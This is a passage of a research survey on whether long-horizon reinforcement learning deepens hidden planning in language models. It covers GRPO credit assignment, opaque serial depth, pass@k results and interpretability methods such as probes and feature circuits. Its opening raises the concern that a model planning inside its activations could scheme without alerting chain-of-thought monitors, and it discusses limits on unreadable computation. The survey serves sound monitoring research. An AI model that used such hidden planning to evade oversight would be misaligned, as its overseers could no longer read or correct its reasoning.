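# Does long-horizon reinforcement learning deepen internal planning in language models? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

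## Where a language model's plan can be held

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers now also train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The tasks have grown long, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a mathematics question, or call tools hundreds of times while it repairs a program.

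Models trained with long-horizon reinforcement learning finish longer jobs than earlier models did, which may mean that they plan further ahead. The later steps of a plan may be represented inside the network or written down in the model's text. People can read a written plan, but reading a network's internals is still slow and uncertain. This matters for safety because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that plans without writing could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text.

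### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes in a passage of text and predicts the next token. The passage enters as lists of numbers, one list per token, and goes through a stack of layers. The essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that current frontier models have about 100 layers. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every passage. The layers use these weights to compute other numbers, called activations, from each passage.

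Each layer of a language model can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but results from higher layers can reach lower ones only through the tokens the model writes, so any long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this limit into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can run without passing through something readable such as a token. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, it grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the activations. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles this bound, but doubling the length of the text raises it very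 little. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper gives upper bounds of 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. These are basic operations such as single additions and multiplications, so one step of a plan would presumably take many of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, if widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit can solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass. However, the result concerns problems of unlimited size and does not rule out short plans.

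Reinforcement learning does not raise this limit in an ordinary transformer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a close variant of the measure that does not change under prompting, reinforcement learning or distillation (training one model to imitate another). This is partly true by definition, because a chain of thought counts as readable text even where training has made it illegible. It is also true because reinforcement learning changes a model's weights without adding layers. If reinforcement learning deepens planning inside the forward pass, it must do so by using the same number of steps better.

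Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, uses "recurrent depth", which seems to mean that some layers run more than once before each token. Raschka notes in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reused layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

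### Four kinds of model

Developers build models in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Further training on requests and suitable replies turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which usually gives short answers. A reasoning-trained model has gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or has learned to imitate a model that did. It writes a long stretch of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. An agentic model has gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with many tool calls, such as repairing a code repository. In long-horizon reinforcement learning, the reward comes only after a long series of tokens or actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that this one final score is the feedback for every decision in the series and doesn't show which decisions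 mattered.

An agent also needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and runs the model again after each action. In a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, separate three things that the literature tends to run together. A task's horizon is the number of actions in sequence that it requires. Context length is how many tokens a model can attend to at once. Memory is whether information persists from one step or session to the next. A harness that keeps summarising can carry a long task through a short context. (A model's time horizon is something else again: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate.)

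### One bug, four places

Suppose an agent is asked to fix an online shop that shows wrong totals to customers abroad because a function in `prices.py` returns an amount without its currency. The fix requires changes to three files: `prices.py` must return both values, `checkout.py` must accept both, and `test_checkout.py` must no longer check for an amount alone.

The model's weights may contain a general procedure, such as finding everything that calls a function after changing what the function returns. This procedure applies to thousands of bugs but isn't specific to any of them, so it is a way of planning and not yet a plan. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model retains from training into planning patterns, which many tasks share, and planning knowledge, which consists of procedures and solutions for particular tasks. An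 agent that had encountered this shop in training might have the recipe itself in its weights. A procedure can also be stored outside the model, as an instruction in the harness.

A plan for this bug can exist in the model's activations. While the agent writes the new return line in `prices.py`, its activations may already represent the line in `checkout.py` that will receive an amount and then a currency. Hanna and Ameisen count such a representation as latent planning only if it causes the later word or concept and also shapes the text before it. Here, it would have to lead the model to write the later line and to put the two values in the matching order now. In their simplest example, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represents "accountant". Later tokens can draw on these activations until the harness cuts the text from the context,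 which removes the activations too.

The chain of thought can hold the same plan as a sentence: "Change the function, then the checkout, then the test." Every later forward pass receives that sentence at the first layer and can do new computation on it, so a written plan can have far more steps than a single pass could work out.

The agent can also write a three-line plan in a file called `plan.md`, tick off each line as it finishes, and reread the file after the harness clears its context. This is an external plan, and another model could continue from it partway through the task. An agent can hold its plan in several of these places at once, and a written plan may only record what the activations already contained.

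### Three readings of longer agent tasks

Before long-horizon training, say, the agent corrected `prices.py` and stopped. Afterwards it repairs all three files. What has the training changed?

Long-horizon reinforcement learning may have deepened planning inside the forward pass, so that a model's activations during its first edit now include a plan for the third. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) state the general hypothesis that later training should strengthen planning because it sets goals that take several steps to reach, whereas base models learn only to predict the next token.

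Another reading is that the model has learned to plan in writing. It would list the files before editing and return to the list after each edit, but no single forward pass would plan further ahead than before. Men and colleagues found some support for this in an artificial world of crafting recipes, where they controlled the training from the start. Models that wrote out how each action would change the world coped better with longer tasks than models that went straight to the next action.

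Under the remaining interpretation, the agent hardly needs to plan. It has learned a reliable routine of running the tests after every edit, reading the error and opening the file that the error names. It reaches the third file because a test fails and the error names that file. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) saw something similar in command-line agents in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained one model to imitate a stronger one, using either the first 4,000 or so tokens of each recorded session or as many as 16,000. With the longer records, the number of successes in which the agent ran into the failure and recovered rose from 61 to 83, and the number in which the failure never appeared rose from 17 to 27. Recoveries made up about three-quarters of successes at every length.

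Small gains in per-step reliability can also let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing about 138. But in *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found a shortfall that per-step reliability does not explain. They tested a small model that solved 82.79% of school mathematics problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of pairs in which the second problem needs the answer to the first, but it solved only 35.06%. The model lacks some further skill, though this may be no more than keeping track of intermediate results.

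Researchers have several methods for telling the readings apart. A probe is a small trained model that tests what information the activations contain, but it can't show whether that information affects the output. The title of *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of language-model agents, describes this gap. Steering tests for an effect by adding or removing a direction in the activations and checking whether the output changes. Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after further training, often using features, which are sparse and often interpretable directions that an auxiliary network finds in the activations. Researchers can also restrict the model's written reasoning. Disabling thinking leaves the separate reasoning block empty, but the model may still write steps in its answer. Requiring an immediate answer prevents it from writing any steps.

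The three readings lead to different expectations for each measurement after long-horizon training:

| Measurement | Deeper latent planning | Planning in writing | Reliable routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, with steering as a check | Later steps become readable earlier, and steering them changes the present step | Little change until the model has written the plan | The next action becomes clearer, later ones do not |
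| Model diffing | New or stronger features for later steps and goals | Changes mostly in features that start, check and revise written reasoning | Changes mostly in features for tools, error messages and habits of checking |
| Thinking disabled or immediate answer | Most of the gain survives | The gain shrinks, and mostly vanishes with immediate answers | The gain survives on familiar tasks only |
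| Planning benchmarks | Gains on unfamiliar problems, even with short answers | Gains that depend on long written reasoning | Gains on problems that resemble the training tasks |
| Removal of external plans | Little loss | Large loss, unless the model can write the plan again elsewhere | Little loss on routine work |

Removing `plan.md` does little to distinguish latent planning from routine, because an agent relying on either would continue without the file. Requiring an immediate answer to an unfamiliar problem distinguishes them better, because a habit of responding to failing tests wouldn't help. Each explanation can also be partly true, even for one model fixing one bug.

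### The ideal comparison, and what spoils it

The cleanest experiment would train two copies of one base model with reinforcement learning, one on short tasks and the other on long tasks, keeping the type of problem, amount of training and harness the same. Researchers would take every measurement in the table on the base model and both copies. Comparing each copy with the base model would show the effect of reinforcement learning, and comparing the two copies would show the effect of task length.

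Motwani and colleagues trained the model Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct on chains of up to five school problems and rewarded only the final answer. Training on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two from 35.06% to 39.42%. A curriculum that worked up to chains of five raised it to 58.51%, and raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.57% to 9.82%. Training on chains of five from the outset did not help, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from the reward. The length of the training tasks therefore made a difference. But the model reasoned in writing and the experiment scored only its answers, so the gain could come from latent planning, written planning or better tracking of intermediate results.

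A model can produce longer output without working on a longer task. In *R-Horizon* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics, with the permitted response growing from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, improved performance by 36.6% on single competition problems and 9.1% on chained pairs. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the cap on interactions during reinforcement learning and found that success levelled off as the cap rose.

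Other experiments control task length well but use supervised training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had mastered the shortest workflows completed 5 of 20 at the next length and none of the 20 longest. With training at the longest length, it completed 17 of those 20. Dang and colleagues found that using about 16,000 tokens of each record instead of 12,000 reduced the number of tasks their agent ever solved from 29 to 26, but raised the average number of successes per solved task from 3.83 to 4.23 out of eight. Solving fewer tasks more consistently looks more like learned routine than planning ahead.

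Most comparisons are much less controlled than these, because they use an older model and a newer one that differ in four ways besides the training.

Model size is the most obvious confound. Hanna and Ameisen found that latent planning grows with size across Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A large agentic model could therefore outperform a small instruction-tuned one on every probe even if reinforcement learning contributed nothing.

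Pretraining data also affect how much reinforcement learning can do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows, first in chess and then in mathematics, that models with longer pretraining improve faster under reinforcement learning and reach higher final performance. The starting point can even determine whether a model learns a behaviour at all. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), one model showed the desired behaviour 3.9% of the time before reinforcement learning, and a copy with preparatory fine-tuning showed it 26.6% of the time. Under sparse rewards, only the fine-tuned copy learned the behaviour. Men and colleagues add that a small amount of long-task data in pretraining substantially improves long-horizon planning, which an outsider could easily mistake for an effect of reinforcement learning.

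Many reasoning-trained models learned through distillation, by imitating a teacher model, and never went through reinforcement learning themselves. Men and colleagues compared a common reinforcement-learning method with a form of distillation where a teacher model scores every token of the student's own attempts. With an ideal teacher, distillation improved general planning patterns under a wider range of conditions than reinforcement learning did, but it could damage the student's existing model of the world when the teacher's procedures were new to the student. Results from distilled models are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

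The harness is the easiest of the four to overlook, but its effect can be large. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's main open measurement problems. Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the default harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. Someone who compared an older model in the default harness with Astra in OpenAI's would mistakenly attribute to training about 37 points that came from the harness.

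## How reinforcement learning on long tasks changes a model

Reinforcement learning can affect planning only by changing a model's weights. Many developers compute these changes with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant.

### One update, step by step

Take the online shop with the wrong totals again. The model makes eight separate attempts at the bug, which diverge because the program picks tokens partly at random. A test script gives each attempt 1 if the shop works and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then measures how far each score lies from the average of the group:

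A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i and A_i is its advantage. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, as does *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice.

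A successful attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer, for example +2.65 when only one attempt in eight succeeds. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why Motwani and colleagues had to train on shorter chains of problems before moving up to chains of five.

GRPO next copies the advantage of an attempt to every token in it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with methods that estimate a separate value for each token. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. For each token it computes ρ, the new probability divided by the old one, and it maximises the average of

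min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip keeps each update small. If ε is 0.2 and a good token has a probability of 10%, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 12%. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Giving every token in an attempt the same credit can reward mistakes and penalize good steps. If a successful attempt opened the wrong file first, the tokens for that step still get +1.73. If a failed attempt edited `prices.py` perfectly but left out the test, the tokens for the edit still get −0.58.

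The errors partly cancel across attempts. Suppose that both successes and one of the failures began by listing the three files. The advantages for that habit add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9. If one success and four failures began in the wrong file, the advantages for that habit add up to about −0.6. So the update favours listing the files, although the procedure never identified the list as the cause of success. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* warns that using a single advantage for all tokens can make updates noisier, and longer attempts presumably make this worse because more irrelevant tokens receive credit. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better than scoring only the final answer but requires a second model that can judge the steps.

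### Why writing is the cheaper route to reward

All eight attempts come from the same weights, which produce identical activations on identical text, apart from rounding error. The attempts therefore differ only in their sampled tokens. GRPO can compare an attempt that listed the files with one that did not, but it can't compare two hidden computations on the same text, because the group contains only one.

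Base models also sometimes write useful steps before any reinforcement learning, which gives the reward something to reinforce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct solutions with long, reflective reasoning among 2,048 samples from a base model on the hardest questions of a mathematics competition. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage of training a trillion-parameter base model as amplifying reasoning tokens that the base model rarely produces.

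Writing out intermediate steps also lets a model do more sequential computation than the fixed number of layers in a single pass allows. Doing the same work in one pass would probably require several layers to change together.

However, GRPO changes what a model writes by changing its internal computation. It adjusts the weights that produce the activations behind a token's probability, and the model uses the same weights for every other token. When the model writes the matching line in `checkout.py`, it also uses activations from the earlier line in `prices.py`, so credit for the later line adjusts the weights that produced those earlier activations. The update could therefore make the model represent more of the second edit while it is still writing the first.

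Pretraining also has this backward effect, but its target for each token is whatever the author of the text wrote next. In GRPO, tests that run hundreds of tokens later determine the credit for the wording of `prices.py`, so a model that anticipates the later edit has an advantage even when making the first one. This is a good reason to expect GRPO to deepen latent planning somewhat.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a model's learned representations stay largely the same throughout reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards that a program can check. It describes the training as nearly linear around the base model, roughly as if the model kept its existing features and only changed how much weight each one gets. This is evidence against the training creating large new planning mechanisms, though a model could still use old features in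 new ways.

Tang and colleagues suggest that their model plans ahead internally. Without being instructed to, it began to divide its reasoning under headings such as "Step 3: Verifying the PMF Sums to One", and they take this as a sign that it decides what the next passage will do before writing it. But they base this on the text alone. A heading is itself a short written plan, and the model may simply be following it when it writes the text below.

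### How long the training attempts have become

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens and sampled 64 attempts per question. DeepSeek then applied GRPO on a larger scale to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose responses lengthened during training. Yue and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens when they compared training algorithms in 2025. In 2026, Tang and colleagues started at about 4,000 tokens and doubled the limit every 800 training steps until it reached about 64,000, more than sixty times the limit in *DeepSeekMath*.

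Longer attempts are not necessarily better planned. Tang and colleagues tracked questions that their model already answered correctly on the first try, and found that its answers kept getting longer. In a test on a smaller model, doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward. They attribute the growth to how the training formula weights answers. Their first stage summed the updates from all tokens, so a correct answer of 10,000 tokens had ten times the weight of a correct answer of 1,000. When they instead averaged the updates over each answer's tokens, length stayed flat. *OR Else* cites earlier work that found a bias towards longer responses in GRPO. Part of the lengthening seen in reasoning models may therefore result from how training weights tokens.

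Writing out reasoning still improves the model's answers, as the last stage of Ring-Zero shows. Tang and colleagues taught one model to answer in three modes with different limits. On the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 68.8% in a mode that averages 2,353 tokens, 90.8% in one that averages 8,085 and 91.4% in one that averages 20,817. The weights are the same in all three modes, so the 22-point gain from the shortest mode to the middle one comes from having more room to write. The longest mode averages about 12,700 more tokens than the middle one but scores less than a point higher.

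Agentic training applies the same kind of credit to a series of actions, so in a successful attempt with 300 tool calls, even the useless calls are reinforced. When an attempt outlasts the context window and the harness has the model continue from a summary, a plan carries over only if it is written in that summary or another note. If the training treats the summary as part of the attempt, the summary's tokens receive credit for what happens afterwards. Training across summaries therefore rewards external plans directly, but it can reward latent planning only within a single context window.

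### Planning as finding a path

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves several results about a much simpler kind of planning. It treats a plan as a path through a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, each arrangement of the blocks is a node and each legal move is a link. The model receives a start and a target and writes the nodes in between, one token each. The proofs mostly assume that the model chooses the next node based only on the target and the current node. The experiments use a one-layer transformer, mainly on a random graph of 100 nodes.

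A model trained to copy example paths reproduces their frequencies. If three of the paths towards some target went from node J to K and one went from J to L, the ideal imitator picks K 75% of the time and L 25%. If no path towards that target passed through J, the training does not constrain what the model does at J when heading for that target. A model that has seen how to get from A to B and from B to C does not combine the two to get from A to C.

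Reinforcement learning escapes this by exploring. For the policy gradient, the basic method behind GRPO, Wang and colleagues prove that an update with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for anything else equals imitation of the valid paths that the model has just produced. The advantage over ordinary imitation is that the examples keep changing. As the model improves, it stumbles on valid paths that were missing from the original data, and then learns from those. (GRPO differs slightly, since its negative advantages also push failed attempts down.)

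But policy-gradient training also makes the model's paths less diverse. On the training pairs of start and target, the probability of a wrong path falls to zero, and the variety of correct paths keeps shrinking even after accuracy has reached 100%. In the experiments, the model ended up with one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs declined as training continued. A penalty for drifting from the original model preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy.

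Q-learning trains the model to estimate how much reward will follow each possible next step. When the only reward came at the end, the estimates for all the intermediate nodes collapsed to the same number and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Training worked when Wang and colleagues rewarded arrival at the target and penalised every step along a link that doesn't exist. The estimate then settles at 1 for a next node that is both linked to the current one and able to reach the target, at 0 if only one of these holds, and at −1 if neither does. Every good next step gets the same top score, so the model keeps its variety of paths. The model can also learn from paths that an older copy of it produced.

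The theory explains how reinforcement learning can improve planning without deeper computation. The trained model has effectively stored in its weights which nodes lead where, and it looks up one good step at a time without first working through the later ones. In the shop example, this is closer to a routine for choosing the next file to open than to a plan for all three. A one-layer network could hardly do otherwise, so we can't infer from this result what a network with 100 layers would learn. The result also suggests a practical difficulty for long tasks, since Q-learning needed a check on every step, and nobody has such a check for most software bugs.

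### New abilities or better selection

The loss of diversity is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them choose more reliably among those they have. The usual measure is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a training run of their own, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts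 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. The researchers checked a base model's correct answers to 25 very hard school problems by hand, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one answer with sound reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) generalizes this, claiming that ordinary training of this kind can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. ProRL (2025) argued instead that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training continues long enough.

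Later work suggests that gains and losses happen together. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the gains did not show in the total. Some of these gains could be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts (presumably counted at an earlier stage, since a group with no successes gives GRPO no signal) raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* likewise finds that learning hard problems expands the range of problems a model can solve but makes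 it forget easier ones.

Tang and colleagues instead see two successive phases. In their trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the early phase discovery, but think it only unlocks abilities that pretraining left dormant. Outside guidance can further extend the limit of what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher model's guidance on problems near that limit raised both pass@1 and pass@256, but the new reasoning came from the teacher, much as in distillation.

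The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches something new is stronger for joining known steps into longer sequences, which is the ability most relevant to planning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had never seen together, and longer chains than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's single steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of this. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for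 tasks where the base model was already doing well.

Other studies have found this skill harder to produce. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning went from chaining two arithmetic problems to chaining three to five, but only if it had first seen examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could solve each problem separately. The model in the string experiments may have learned some chaining in pretraining, which would explain the difference. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. So there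 seems to be a fairly good case for training on long tasks instead of many short ones.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models went on to solve larger problems and use expressions with new structures, but they stayed weak on expressions that nest towards the right, such as 50 − (4 × (3 + 7)). A model that writes this from left to right must commit to "50 −" before it has written anything in the brackets. The weakness may have another cause, but one would expect it if training had improved how the models join written steps more than how they anticipate later ones.

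The dispute doesn't settle whether a model holds its plan internally or in the text it writes. Suppose a base model lists the files to change in one attempt out of fifty, and after training it does so in forty. By the pass@k measure it may have gained no ability, yet it plans far more often. A model could also learn a new skill of combining functions and use it only in writing. The pass@k results come mostly from single-turn questions, and Yue and colleagues suggest that training with many rounds of interaction might produce abilities that are more novel.

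### Agents that cannot write

Reinforcement learning has produced internal planning outside language models. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a neural network that had learned the game from 250 million moves. The network was model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no model of how moves change the board and no search procedure.

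They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The predicted moves often formed complete routes from boxes to targets, and some routes changed after the agent seemingly found them blocked.

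Bush and colleagues then tested whether these plans affected the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and added the probes' directions to the agent's activations to make it prefer the long one. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of trials for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Directions from untrained probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan in its activations became more accurate. This ability to use extra time appeared at about the same stage of training as the plans.

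The Sokoban agent can output only moves, and using a move as a reminder would waste time or spoil the puzzle. When success required planning ahead, the plan could form almost nowhere but in the agent's activations. A language model under the same pressure can write its plan down, and GRPO can reinforce the written plan directly. The Sokoban result therefore shows that rewarding success alone can create latent plans, but it is little evidence of how often this happens when a model can write its plans down.

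The networks also differ. The Sokoban agent runs its layers three times for each move and carries its internal state over to the next, so its hidden computation can continue throughout the game. An ordinary transformer has to pass such long computations through tokens. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more conventional layered design. A closer test for language models would be long-horizon training in which the model may output actions but no reasoning or notes.

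## How plans are detected inside a forward pass

Every plan in Sokoban consists of squares and directions, so researchers knew what to look for inside the Sokoban agent. A language model's plan could concern any word, fact or action. Researchers therefore use tasks in which a later word restricts the words before it, such as a rhyme at the end of a line, and look for signs of that word in the activations before the model writes it. The main methods, from weakest to strongest, are probes, steering, activation patching and feature circuits.

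### Probes

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict later tokens. A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a learned matrix W, adds a learned vector b, and applies softmax to get a probability for every token. In ordinary text, the probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

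In rhyming couplets, probes at the line break predicted the last word of the second line far more accurately than probes predicted words at the same distance in ordinary text. That last word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In Gemma-3 models, probes at the line break were also more accurate than probes at the first token of the second line, by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 38 points at 27 billion.

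A probe's success doesn't prove that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, a probe can learn to predict that 10 will come three numbers later, because 4 always leads to 10. But the model only has to add 2 each time, so it need not represent 10 yet, and 10 has no influence on the 6 and 8 before it. A probe on a couplet could succeed in the same way, by detecting that the first line ended in "fright" and learning that the second often ends in "night".

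Hanna and Ameisen showed that this gap occurs in practice. They asked models to continue a children's story with one sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to the other story's animal, and most kept the original. The choice may partly depend on activations at other tokens, which they did not replace. But the sentences also show little sign of preparing for a particular animal. For example, one model introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

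### Steering and activation patching

To find out whether a representation has any effect, researchers have to change it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, built steering vectors from averages. To push a model from rhymes with "sick" towards rhymes with "pain", they computed

v = 1.5 × (average activation for "pain" lines − average activation for "sick" lines)

and added v to the activation of a single token in a single layer. If the second line then ends in "rain", the activation at that token can affect the rhyme. However, the average difference between two groups of lines may include more than their rhymes, and a strong push can produce activations that the model would never produce by itself.

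Activation patching avoids the second problem by copying an activation from another run of the same model. Ma and Rui took a first line ending in "silent doom" and copied in an activation from the same line ending in "silent dread". The model then finished the second line with "a creaking bed". When they copied activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, or set them to zero, the model almost never produced a rhyme for "dread". Patching shows that something at the patched token matters, but it can't identify which concept, because it replaces the whole activation.

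### Feature circuits

A feature circuit shows which concepts affect which others. To build one, researchers first train transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce what the MLP in each transformer layer does. The MLP is the block that processes each token's activations separately. A transcoder converts the MLP's input into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and computes the MLP's output from the few that are active. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the passages that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

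An algorithm then calculates how much each feature directly adds to later features and to the output. It treats the model's attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on, and how strongly) as fixed, which makes these contributions exact but leaves the patterns unexplained. For "Someone who handles financial records is", the circuit runs from features for financial records to a feature for "accountant", then to features that promote "an". This circuit is a hypothesis, because transcoders only approximate the original model's computations. Researchers test it by ablating a feature (setting it to zero) or boosting it in the original model.

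### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's definition has two conditions. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to write a particular word later. In backward planning, the representation also makes the text before that word suit it. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the forward condition but not the backward one, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

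Nainani and colleagues also use two criteria, which a program can largely check. A feature shows future-token encoding if a later token, the target, is among the tokens it most directly promotes. It has precursor influence if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the target, and removes the target from the output.

The two schemes differ mainly in how they treat the words before the target. Precursor influence requires only that these words change, so an intervention that derails the sentence could meet it. Nainani and colleagues therefore set aside cases where the output turned into nonsense, as well as cases where the target word was already in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition is closer to what people mean by planning, but it is harder to measure because someone has to judge whether a context suits a word.

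Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to short programming tasks with Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model chose the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote "1" and failed the task's test. This task is closer to the shop repair than a rhyme is. However, the earliest such feature was in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted", where the model has done very little computation, so it may reflect a learned association between sorting and "1" more than a plan for this program.

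### The couplet experiment on Claude

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features across all layers to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. When they asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

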